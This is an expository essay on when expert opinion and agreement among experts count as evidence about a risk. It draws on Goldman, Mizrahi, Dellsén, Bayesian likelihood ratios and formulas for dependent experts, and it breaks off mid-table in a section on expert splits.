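# Expert Opinion as Evidence about a Risk, and the Objection That Experts Are Biased

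## What it means to use expert opinion as evidence

Using expert opinion as evidence means changing one's estimate of something because of what people who have studied it believe, without redoing their work. Nearly everyone does this about large risks, and epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, has a literature on when it is reasonable. The problem usually arises when researchers say that a chemical, a reactor or a line of experiments is dangerous, and an outsider has neither the training nor the time to check. Someone then objects that the warning should be discounted because the researchers' grants depend on the danger, or because worried people are the ones who go into the field. The outsider cannot directly check this objection either.

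Smaller decisions also rely on expert opinion. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions deciding whether to get a booster vaccine, cut out sugar, or buy a beachfront house despite predictions about sea level. Very few people could answer even one of these questions from the data.

### Experts and novices

The usual starting point is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition in *Experts* (2001). An expert has far more true beliefs about a domain than most people do, and also has the skill to work out true answers to new questions in it. An expert must also meet a minimum standard, because someone who avoids a few popular errors in a badly misinformed society is still not an expert. Since a person could meet this definition and be unknown, or have the title, the post and the newspaper quotations without meeting it, Goldman separates being an expert from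 having a reputation as one, which only requires that many people believe it. Outsiders see the reputation and have to infer whether the person is an expert.

Counting true beliefs can misidentify someone as an expert. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a friend who is a great mathematician and immediately answers every question. Max acquires many true mathematical beliefs, but nobody would call Max a mathematician. Grundmann prefers to define experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it, provided that the two together make them competent enough. This matters for warnings because a person who accurately repeats a colleague's view does not add a second assessment of the danger.

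Goldman defines a novice as someone who has no opinions in the domain, or too little confidence in them to judge experts by them. Being a novice has nothing to do with general intelligence. A distinguished physicist, for example, is usually a novice about vaccines. The novice lacks first-order evidence, meaning the data and arguments about the risk itself. Goldman uses R for the expert's reasons for a conclusion and R* for the novice's reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. A toxicologist's R might include dose-response curves from animal studies. An outsider's R* might be that the toxicologist has worked on the compound for twenty years and that a rival laboratory found the same thing. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman answers that R* can be a good reason even for someone who cannot understand R.

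Using expert opinion as evidence is harder when two experts disagree and both sound competent to a novice. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: how the two experts deal with each other's arguments, how many other experts side with each, what third parties think of their competence (credentials included), their interests and biases, and how their past claims turned out. Levy thinks novices cannot use this list in the cases where it would matter most. A novice would need to know a good deal about how climate science works to tell whether climate scientists agree because of the evidence or because of pressure to conform. Contrarians also have credentialed experts, and each side accuses the other of having bad incentives.

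Levy seems right that nothing on the list will settle a well-organised dispute for someone who starts with no idea whom to trust. But evidence can be useful without settling the dispute. An outsider who raises their estimate of a harm's probability from 10% to 20% has learned something, and we can say exactly when that change is justified.

### When an opinion counts as evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

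odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Goldman applies it to opinions by treating an expert's belief in the claim as the evidence. An expert's warning is evidence of a danger if the expert is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence.

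Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new solvent is harmful. A toxicologist who warns against 80% of harmful solvents then warns against this one. How much the outsider should change that estimate depends on how often the toxicologist also warns against harmless solvents.

| Chance of a warning if the solvent is harmless | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability of harm after a warning | Probability of harm after no warning |
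|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

The reply that researchers "would say that" is a claim about the left-hand column. The strongest version puts the outsider in the bottom row, where neither the warning nor its absence has any value as evidence. A milder version, that the toxicologist is merely too quick to warn, puts the outsider in the middle row, where the warning is still some evidence.

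In the top row, half of the warnings are false alarms, yet each one is good evidence because it raises the outsider's estimate from 20% to 50%. If the outsider had started at 1%, the same warning would have raised the estimate to about 4%. About 96 in 100 such warnings would be false alarms, but each would still make the harm seem roughly four times as likely as before. How often an expert turns out to be right is therefore a poor measure of how much the expert's opinion is worth, especially when the harm is rare.

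No outsider knows these percentages, but under the rule, the right question is how differently the experts would be talking if the danger did not exist.

### What "experts are worried" can mean

Bayes' rule applies only to a definite claim, and reports of expert worry often leave the claim vague. The experts may agree that a harm will happen, that it has a stated probability, or only that it deserves attention.

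Imagine ten volcanologists who each put the chance of a major eruption near a city in the next decade at 5%. If asked for a yes or no, all ten would say it will not happen, but they might all still want an evacuation plan. A headline saying that scientists expect an eruption would misstate their view, and a critic who pointed out that nobody has shown an eruption is coming would refute the headline but not the 5% estimate. *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* states the general rule that an expert's testimony cannot justify a listener in believing something more firmly than the expert does.

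A stated probability can also move different listeners in opposite directions. On hearing 5%, someone who had put the chance of the eruption at one in a thousand should probably become more worried, and someone who had put it at 40% should become less worried. How far they should move depends partly on whether the experts are well calibrated. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, explain calibration with the example of guessing the number of marbles in a jar. A guesser who gives ranges meant to contain the true number 90% of the time is calibrated if they contain it about that often, and overconfident if they contain it less often. Calibration is harder to check when experts use words instead of numbers. Rae and Alexander point out that people read phrases such as "medium likelihood" so differently that two experts who choose the same phrase may have quite different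 numbers in mind.

Agreement that a risk deserves attention is weaker than either of the others as a claim about the future. Many experts can agree that a harm is likely enough to take seriously while their estimates range from 2% to 40%. That is enough for some decisions, because a city can draw up an evacuation plan without knowing whether the figure is 5% or 15%. But "deserves attention" also contains a judgement about how bad the harm would be and how much it is worth spending to avoid it, which is why a 5% chance of rain causes little concern. Rae and Alexander want a clear line between experts' estimates and their value judgements, and they think experts should claim a part in a decision only as far as they have something to offer. The volcanologists know more about magma than the city council does, but it is much less clear that they know more about how the council should divide its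 budget.

### When expert judgement is reliable

Whether a real expert's judgement deserves a high likelihood ratio depends a good deal on the kind of work the expert does. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing camps, as Kahneman had spent his career documenting intuitions that fail and Klein studied experts whose intuitions work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the environment has to be predictable and that the person has to have had the chance to learn its regularities.

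Their examples illustrate these conditions. Experienced fire commanders usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if they expect it to work. This goes well because they have seen many fires and learned each time what the fire did next. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Clinical psychologists did much worse. In the 1950s Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinicians, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, on matters such as academic success and violence.

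People can't tell which group they belong to by how sure they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. The training school's figures showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt that he knew.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback should be immediate and accurate, and that it can be accurate only if the task is predictable. This may explain why findings about experts had long seemed contradictory. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers with a low opinion of experts had mostly studied fields like clinical psychology, while those with a high opinion had studied fields like physics.

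Rare disasters meet these conditions poorly. An engineer who estimates the yearly chance of a reactor meltdown may work for forty years without seeing one, and would learn little from that about whether the estimate was right. Rae and Alexander write that experts on such risks have too few past cases to compare a new one with, and that they also get no feedback that would improve their judgement. Some standards for safety-critical equipment set target failure rates so low that no amount of testing could show whether the equipment meets them, so the people who estimate those rates never find out how well they did. Rae and Alexander report that experts tend to give narrower ranges than laypeople on such questions without being more accurate. If a harm has never happened, experts have no past cases to learn from.

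Experts can still know something about an unprecedented harm if they understand what would cause it. An engineer can calculate the load that would bring down a particular bridge without having seen it collapse. Rae and Alexander take roughly this view. They think expert opinion may well deserve extra weight, but only on questions where the chain of cause and effect is local and well understood. Every form of expertise is weakest when there are no past cases and the mechanism is also poorly understood. This applies to reassurance as much as to alarm, because an expert who says an unprecedented accident could never happen has had no more feedback than one who fears it.

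### Mizrahi's objection

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi draws a much more general conclusion from research of this kind. *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (Mizrahi, 2013) argues that an expert's say-so supports a claim only if it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of expert performance show that it does not. In a 2016 reply to critics, Mizrahi also states this standard as a requirement that experts be right significantly more often than people without their training. The argument concerns a lone expert's word on an unsettled question, and Mizrahi explicitly sets aside appeals to what most experts agree on.

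Mizrahi's main evidence is Philip Tetlock's long study of predictions, in which academics, economists, policymakers and journalists did only slightly better than chance. Mizrahi also cites findings from medicine, economics and psychology, and asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One medical finding is that a physician's diagnosis has a one in twelve chance of being wrong in a way that could do serious harm, which is alarming but far less than an even chance. Senior physicians were no better than interns at predicting what care elderly patients would want at the end of life, but interns are also doctors. Emergency staff at Cook County Hospital correctly diagnosed 75% of heart attacks by their own judgement and 95% with a step-by-step procedure, which is a good reason to use the procedure but does not show that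 their unaided judgement was worthless.

The watch comparison is also misleading, because a watch shows one of 720 minutes rather than answering a yes-or-no question. If it showed the right minute 55% of the time, a glance at it would raise the probability of the minute shown from 1 in 720 to 55%. Many of the questions people put to experts also have many possible answers. As Goldman says, a patient is in effect asking which of tens of thousands of medicines will help, and a doctor is unlikely to find the right one by guessing. Even on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, a source that is right 55% of the time on either answer has a likelihood ratio of 55 to 45, or about 1.2. That is still weak evidence, and Mizrahi's further claim that a bad reason is no reason at all does not follow.

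The fullest reply came from another philosopher, Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*. Seidel first argues that people who do no better than chance are by definition not experts, whatever others take them for, but admits that this is risky, since it would protect experts from any bad result. Seidel's two other points are stronger. Most of Mizrahi's studies come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many causes interact, so poor forecasting in those fields is little evidence against experts in chemistry. Experts also do much more than forecast. A historian who tells students what happened is reporting what the field has established, and a bad record at predicting wars would be no reason to doubt that report.

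That is a good defence of experts in general but a weaker one of experts who warn of a danger, because a warning is a prediction. In *Mizrahi and Seidel* (2015), Hinton reviews the exchange and concludes that Mizrahi is right that expert predictions are unreliable, and that Seidel is right not to extend this finding to expert opinion as a whole. If Hinton is right, the finding applies to many of the warnings that outsiders most want to assess.

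It is uncertain how badly this damages them, because hardly anyone has measured it. Rae and Alexander cite a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright of eight studies that compared experts' judgements of risk with laypeople's. The studies could show that the two groups gave different answers, but none showed whose answers were more accurate.

Warnings also tend to combine different kinds of claims. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting what a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will do to global temperature, which is largely physics, with predicting how governments will respond to climate change, which is the kind of question Tetlock's forecasters got wrong. A toxicologist who says that a solvent will cause cancers in a particular town is likewise making claims about what the solvent does to living tissue, how much of it the residents will breathe in over thirty years, and whether a regulator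 will step in first. An outsider has good reason to give the toxicologist's word a high likelihood ratio on the solvent's effects on tissue, a lower one on the exposure, and one close to 1 on whether the regulator will act.

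## When agreement among experts adds evidence

Outsiders are more likely to hear that dozens of toxicologists agree than to hear from only one, and agreement seems as if it should count for far more than one person's word. In the solvent example, the starting chance of harm is 20% and each toxicologist's warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the ratios multiply, one warning raises the outsider's estimate from 20% to 50%, a second raises it to 80% and a third to 94%. After ten warnings, the outsider would put the chance that the solvent is harmless at about 1 in 260,000.

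Ten toxicologists' opinions don't justify that much confidence, because they may all have read the same study. Multiplying the ratios is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one expert's opinion doesn't help you predict another's. Experts who read the same journals and talk to each other don't meet that condition, so the outsider needs to know how much evidence their agreement still provides.

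### What a second believer adds

Goldman works this out for two experts. Let H be the claim, X the first expert's belief in it and Y the second's. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is:

P(X and Y, if H is true) ÷ P(X and Y, if H is false)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The ratio therefore splits into two parts:

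[P(X, if H is true) ÷ P(X, if H is false)] × [P(Y, given X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y, given X, if H is false)]

The left-hand bracket is the evidence the outsider already had from the first expert, and the right-hand bracket is whatever the second expert adds.

Now suppose that the first expert is a guru and the second is a follower who believes whatever the guru believes. Given the guru's belief, the follower is certain to share it, whether H is true or false. Both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are therefore 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the follower adds no evidence. A thousand more followers would add none either, even though they are exactly as accurate as the guru. Goldman uses this case to criticize a method by the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess and so could let a guru gain influence by recruiting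 followers.

A follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 40% of the time also adds no evidence by agreeing, provided that the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The table applies this idea to a second toxicologist who warns against the solvent after the first has done so.

| Second toxicologist | Chance of also warning if the solvent is harmful | Chance of also warning if it is harmless | Likelihood ratio added | Probability of harm after both warnings |
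|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Repeats the first 40% of the time, at random | 40% | 40% | 1 | 50% |
| Starts from the first one's report but checks it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Works separately | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

The third row shows that agreement can be evidence without full independence. The second expert only has to be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach the same conclusion without relying on the first, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or the second may hear the first one's reasons, think of objections the first had not considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. Most scientific agreement is probably of the second kind. Goldman thinks a novice may often presume at least partial independence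 among scientists, because they have some incentive to find fault with each other's work.

That presumption does not justify settling a dispute by counting the experts on each side. A smaller group can provide more evidence than a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. The example works only if creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary biologists do on theirs, and Levy would probably say that a novice cannot check this. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that an outsider who knows of no link between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagrees, because when two people work in the same field, a third expert has very often influenced both.

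### Coady's reply

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, calls the idea behind the guru example the non-independence principle and argues that it is not true in general. Alves and Posselt set out his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate. The probabilities in the formula measure what it is rational for the outsider to believe, and Coady objects that Goldman holds them fixed, even though learning that someone else has chosen to follow the expert might change them. If sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record believe the forecast, that is a reason to trust it more, even if they only repeat it. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, a skill Coady calls meta-expertise.

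An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this reply makes. A forecaster predicts a cold day, which had a 50% chance beforehand. An outsider thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. For the outsider, the forecast alone raises the probability of a cold day to 70%. A neighbour who has followed the forecasts for years would believe a good forecaster 90% of the time and a guesser 30% of the time. When the outsider learns that the neighbour believes this forecast, the probability rises to 80%.

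The neighbour knows nothing about the weather and copied the whole opinion, but that opinion is still evidence. Goldman's formula gives the same answer if it includes the outsider's doubt about the forecaster. Given a forecast of cold, the neighbour has a 69% chance of believing it if the day will be cold and a 40% chance if it will not, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters. So the neighbour is not a non-discriminating reflector from the outsider's point of view.

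A second neighbour who judged the forecaster separately and just as well would raise the probability to 86%. No number of neighbours could raise it above 90%, because they can only show that the forecaster is a good one, and good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had simply accepted the findings of a few colleagues, their acceptance would still be a reason to believe that humans are warming the planet, because they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust. This seems right, within the same limit. Their acceptance can show that the leading researchers are trustworthy, but it can't make the conclusion more certain than the findings of trustworthy researchers would make it.

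Alexandra is less convinced when Coady defends rumours in a similar way. Coady argues that people tend not to pass on stories they find implausible, so a rumour that has spread widely has passed many small checks. But a group that shares false beliefs will find some false stories plausible. Blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christian children, spread among antisemitic populations in medieval Europe, and its spread was no reason to believe it. Workplace rumours, by contrast, tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they spread. Alexandra thinks this is because colleagues lose something by believing a false rumour, some of them have relevant information, and they know who is unreliable. One could ask whether similar conditions hold for scientists who repeat a warning.

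### Which version of the claim survives

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses the example of a logic exam. You are stuck on a question, so you look at the papers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. If Chad copies blindly, his answer adds no evidence, and you have only Anna's answer against Beth's. If he copies only from people he has judged to be good at logic, his answer is evidence that he thinks Beth is reliable, which is the situation Coady has in mind. But if you already knew that Chad had judged Beth reliable, his copied answer would add nothing, and you would have the same reason to trust Beth if he had missed the exam. The evidence is Chad's judgement of Beth, and it should be counted once.

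Opinions can also be dependent when nobody copies anybody. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people determine the sex of chickens by how the birds strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. If they all call a particular chicken male, the chance that it is male is still 90%, because you could already infer everyone else's verdict from the first person's. Barnett therefore treats two opinions as dependent if you could have predicted the second from the first, whatever the reason.

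A second opinion is worthless if you can predict it with certainty, but it can be worthless even if you can't. Barnett also imagines Chad rolling a die, copying Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, and writing the opposite answer if he does. You can't be sure what he will write, and he is right more often than not, but his answer depends only on Beth's answer and the die. Goldman's ratio is one here, because Chad has a five in six chance of agreeing with Beth whether she is right or wrong.

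Goldman's claim therefore holds only as a claim about the outsider's probabilities, rather than about who influenced whom. A second opinion adds support for an expert's claim only if, given the first opinion and everything else the outsider knows, that second opinion was more likely if the expert's claim is true than if it is false. The looser version of Goldman's claim, that an opinion taken from someone else never adds support, is false.

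Some links between experts are therefore harmless or even useful. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more autonomously. Experts who influence each other agree more often, and the proof assumes that they agree no more often on true claims, so all the extra agreement must be on false ones. Assuming instead that they agree no more often on false claims would reverse the result. Wright concludes that mathematics alone cannot settle whether autonomy makes agreement more reliable, because the answer depends on how the experts reason with each other. Two experts who exchange arguments may form better opinions, though dependent ones, because together they can rule out alternatives that neither could have ruled out alone.

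Agreement can even be stronger evidence than it would be if the experts' errors were independent. Barnett supposes that Beth and Chad are each right five times in six. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 25 in 26, or about 96%. If their strengths are so different that they never make the same mistake, an answer they agree on is certain to be right. Real experts won't be that complementary, but this is a reason to give more weight to agreement between a toxicologist and an epidemiologist than to agreement between two toxicologists.

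### Putting a number on dependence

For numerical estimates, statisticians can say how many independent experts a dependent group is worth. The usual formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If n experts make errors that correlate at r, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. The correlation r is 0 when one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 when their errors rise and fall together perfectly.

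If each expert's error has variance v, meaning the average squared size of the error, then the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v ÷ n. If the errors of each pair of experts instead have correlation r, the experts share some of their error, and the variance of the average becomes v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. Dividing v by this variance gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well, which is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

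With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the calculation is 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. As n grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ r.

| Correlation between errors | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ from expert to expert. Suppose each expert's forecast of the sea level at a harbour is typically wrong by 10 centimetres. The average of 100 forecasts would typically be wrong by 1 centimetre if their errors were independent, but by about 5.5 centimetres if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, the typical error would still be about 5.5 centimetres after averaging a million forecasts.

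The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how strong a hundred warnings about the solvent are as evidence, although the formula is meant for numerical estimates and warnings are yes-or-no statements. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred warnings with a likelihood ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of about 90. That would raise the outsider's estimate from 20% to 96%, or from 1% to a little under 50%. This is strong evidence, but much weaker than ten independent warnings would be.

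The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair of them has the same correlation, and that their errors centre on zero. If the whole field always overestimates by the same amount, that error does not appear in r, and the formula makes the group look more accurate than it is. Clemen and Winkler give special attention to errors that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, which they think is often a reasonable approximation.

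In real fields, the assumption of equal correlation tends to fail because experts belong to different schools and research groups. Ninety toxicologists from one school whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, while ten from scattered laboratories whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide about as much as 5.3. These figures illustrate Goldman's point about small groups. They also help to explain a result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu describe in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009). Hogarth's result is that a panel gains more from adding experts who lower its average correlation than from simply adding the best individuals.

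The value of r is hard to estimate in practice because it is the correlation between experts' errors, and calculating that requires knowing the right answers. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts' judgements, which range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They also describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, with an average correlation of 0.60. Using these figures as r would underrate the experts, since good judges agree partly because they are all tracking the truth.

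*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) examines expert estimates of 586 quantities whose true values are known. The estimates came from 698 experts on 40 panels, who gave a median and a 90% range for each quantity they estimated. Cooke looked at where the true value fell within each expert's range of uncertainty and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. If errors correlate at about that level, even a very large panel provides no more evidence than 2.6 independent experts would.

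The same data are evidence against the assumption of normal errors. A few misses were so large that the average error kept jumping as Cooke added more forecasts, and averaging the experts' best guesses was only slightly better than picking an expert at random. Combining their whole probability distributions worked much better. In an earlier study of 49 panels, it gave an average error of 3.8 times the true value, against more than 1,400 times for averaged best guesses. Agreement also did not identify the good panels. On well-calibrated panels, experts who agreed more with their colleagues about which true values fell inside their ranges tended to be better calibrated themselves, but on poorly calibrated panels they tended to be worse. An outsider who doesn't know whether a panel is well calibrated therefore cannot learn much from its experts' agreement.

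### Majorities and Condorcet's theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question, has the same chance of being right, above one half, and votes independently of the others given the true answer. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 63% of the time, in a group of 101 about 84%, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9%. Under these assumptions, the majority of a large group would be highly reliable even if its members were as unreliable as Mizrahi says experts are.

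The majority may be no more accurate than a single person if the votes aren't independent. If 1,000 of the 1,001 people copy the remaining one, the majority is right only as often as that person, which is 55% of the time. A less extreme case is probably closer to how science goes wrong. Suppose the available data point the right way on four questions out of five, and each expert is right 70% of the time on those. On the fifth, the data are misleading, and each expert is right only 30% of the time. As more experts vote, the majority becomes almost always right on the first four and almost always wrong on the fifth, so its overall accuracy never rises above about 80%.

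Relying on majority opinion also risks counting the same opinions twice. Barnett imagines Dawn, who looks at the answers of three reliable friends and adopts the most popular one. Dawn may be more reliable than any one of the friends, but Dawn's answer adds no evidence for someone who has already seen theirs. A committee that surveys a field and endorses its majority view is in the same position. Its report is a good source for an outsider who has read nothing else, but the committee should not count as one more expert on the majority's side.

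### Where dependence comes from

Shared data are the most obvious source of correlation between experts. Broomell and Budescu built a model in which experts form estimates by weighing pieces of information, and found that the correlation between experts depended most on how strongly the pieces of information correlated with each other. If two experts each read a single, different indicator without error, their estimates correlate exactly as strongly as the indicators do. One toxicologist might rely on studies of rats and another on studies of mice. They would have no data in common, but if rats and mice both break the solvent down in a way that humans don't, both toxicologists would be wrong.

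If experts in a field all rely on the same misleading data, they can all be wrong, however carefully each of them reads it. This shared reliance is one of the easier kinds of dependence for a novice to notice, because review articles usually list the studies behind a conclusion. Someone with no training can see whether forty papers rest on forty sets of measurements or on two. Different types of evidence, such as animal experiments and the health records of exposed workers, are also worth looking for because they are less likely to mislead in the same direction.

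Low correlation between experts' judgments isn't always a good sign. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the judgments of experts who make more random mistakes also correlate less with each other, so what looks like healthy diversity in a field can be the result of carelessness.

Shared training works differently, because it tends to give people the same gaps in their knowledge. In one version of Barnett's exam, nobody copies, but the students all had the same teacher, who explained some topics well and others badly. They get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. Experts who learned from the same few textbooks could likewise all miss the same problem. A novice can find out where and in which discipline the experts studied, and whether people in neighbouring disciplines who have looked at the question agree with them. It is much harder to tell whether the training left out anything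 important. Good training also makes experts agree, because it leads them to the correct answer.

Deference to a few leaders is the case closest to Goldman's guru. It can also arise through committees. Wright describes the expert commissions that Norway and Sweden appoint to prepare legislation. These often present a consensus because consensus reports are thought to have more influence, which can put pressure on individual members to go along. The number of signatures is then weak evidence of how many people examined the question, and unanimity may be a sign of conformity. If the leaders are wrong, the whole field is wrong, but one person who checks their work can expose the mistake. An outsider can look for signs that people do check it, such as signatories who have published their own research on the question, or junior researchers who have contradicted a leading figure and kept their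 careers.

Telling experts to think for themselves would reduce deference but do little about the other sources of agreement. Wright points out that ten identical experts deciding autonomously would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Wright therefore also wants groups to include people with different skills and background knowledge, who are more likely to object to different things.

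Shared assumptions are the hardest source to detect, because experts who all take something for granted have no reason to mention it. Goldman makes a similar point about a bias shared by a whole discipline, which novices find difficult to see. Even experts who gather their own data and defer to nobody can share an assumption. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in every thousand times it is needed. If every engineer assumes that the pumps fail independently, every engineer will calculate that both fail together once in a million times. But the pumps stand in the same basement, and once in every ten thousand times a flood there will disable both, so the engineers' figure is about a hundred times too low. A novice is unlikely to spot this, but can ask whether anyone with a different background has checked the calculation, since a flood specialist is more likely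 than another reactor engineer to ask where the pumps are.

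## What disagreement among experts shows about a risk

Deference can make a whole field agree on something false, so complete agreement deserves some suspicion. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus, where a large majority of experts accept a claim but some do not, can be stronger evidence for the claim than unanimity, where virtually no expert rejects or doubts it.

### Why a few dissenters can help

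People conform most when everyone around them agrees, and much less once a single person dissents. Scientists also conform. In the early twentieth century the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, a form of radiation like X-rays. N-rays do not exist, but several other French physicists then reported seeing them, and most of their colleagues in France came to believe the rays were real.

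Dellsén asks the outsider to consider groupthink, meaning that once a majority accepted the claim, nearly everyone else adopted it without looking at the evidence. Groupthink would tend to produce unanimity, so it is more likely when the experts are unanimous than when there are a few holdouts. But unanimity also means that more experts accept the claim, so the outsider has to calculate which effect is larger.

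Suppose the outsider already knows that most experts accept the claim, and then learns exactly how many do. Let E be that number and g the probability of groupthink. The likelihood ratio of E is:

[g × P(E, if groupthink) + (1 − g) × P(E, if no groupthink and the claim is true)] ÷ [g × P(E, if groupthink) + (1 − g) × P(E, if no groupthink and the claim is false)]

The groupthink term is the same in the numerator and the denominator, because people who copy the majority do so whether the majority is right or wrong. The larger that term is compared with the others, the closer the ratio is to 1.

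In Dellsén's example, at least 51 of 100 experts accept the claim, and the probability of groupthink is 1%. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The table adds two invented figures: with groupthink, there is a 30% chance of complete agreement and a 2% chance of exactly 95 acceptances.

| Experts who accept the claim | Chance under groupthink | Chance if the claim is true, without groupthink | Likelihood ratio |
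|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 30% | 0.6% | 2.9 |
| 95 of 100 | 2% | 18.5% | about 900 |

If the claim is false and nobody copies, the chance of either result is too small to matter. In Dellsén's own version, the claim had the most support when 95 experts accepted it, and about as much support when all of them did as when 86 did. Dissent therefore increases support only when it is slight.

The result also depends on the experts being fallible. If the evidence were so clear that each expert had a 99.9% chance of accepting a true claim, complete agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 315, and 95 acceptances a ratio of almost exactly 1. Dellsén accepts this limit and excludes claims that nobody expects experts to get wrong, such as that the Earth is roughly spherical or that bacteria cause tuberculosis.

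Dellsén's main example is the claim that humans are causing climate change. A 2013 study found that, among climate science abstracts that took a position on this claim, 97.1% endorsed it, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% were uncertain. Dellsén thinks this is probably stronger evidence for an outsider than 100% agreement would have been.

Dellsén's argument seems right about copying, but experts can also make the same mistake without copying one another. He assumes that experts who don't copy will almost never agree on something false, but the engineers who all assumed that two backup pumps would fail independently did. A few dissenters give us reason to think that people in a field can speak up, but not that the field's data or shared assumptions are sound.

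### Manufactured dissent

Interested parties sometimes foster dissent by finding and promoting individual scientists who reject a consensus. Historians call this the tobacco strategy. Dellsén says that climate sceptics' success in finding such scientists should make the consensus more credible, not less.

Dissent is evidence against groupthink only if groupthink would have made it less likely, and a company that pays for dissenters may be able to find them even in a conformist field. If 98% of 5,000 scientists accept a claim, 100 do not, which is enough to supply television debates for years. Their appearance on television then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about as likely with groupthink as without it, so an outsider should mostly ignore it.

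To recognise manufactured dissent, an outsider can ask who pays the dissenters, whether they argue their case in the field's journals or mainly in newspapers and hearings, and how they treat the other side's arguments. *Expert Disagreement* (Sandman, 2017) draws on four decades of advising organisations on risk controversies. Sandman used to ask clients' experts what their opponents' best arguments were, and surprisingly often they thought the question unfair, even in confidence. An expert who is trying to find the truth should be able to name those arguments. These checks can't show that a paid dissenter is wrong, but they help an outsider judge whether the dissent would exist without the sponsor.

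### Two hasty conclusions from a split

When experts divide more evenly, the split is evidence of safety only if it is more likely when the thing is safe than when it is dangerous. Many people nevertheless conclude from such a split that there is no reason to worry. According to *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people who believe that scientists disagree about climate change are less willing to support action on it.

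Two toxicologists, working separately, assess the same solvent, which has a 20% starting chance of harm. One warns against it and the other does not.

| Chance that each warns if it is harmful | Chance that each warns if it is harmless | Probability of harm after the split |
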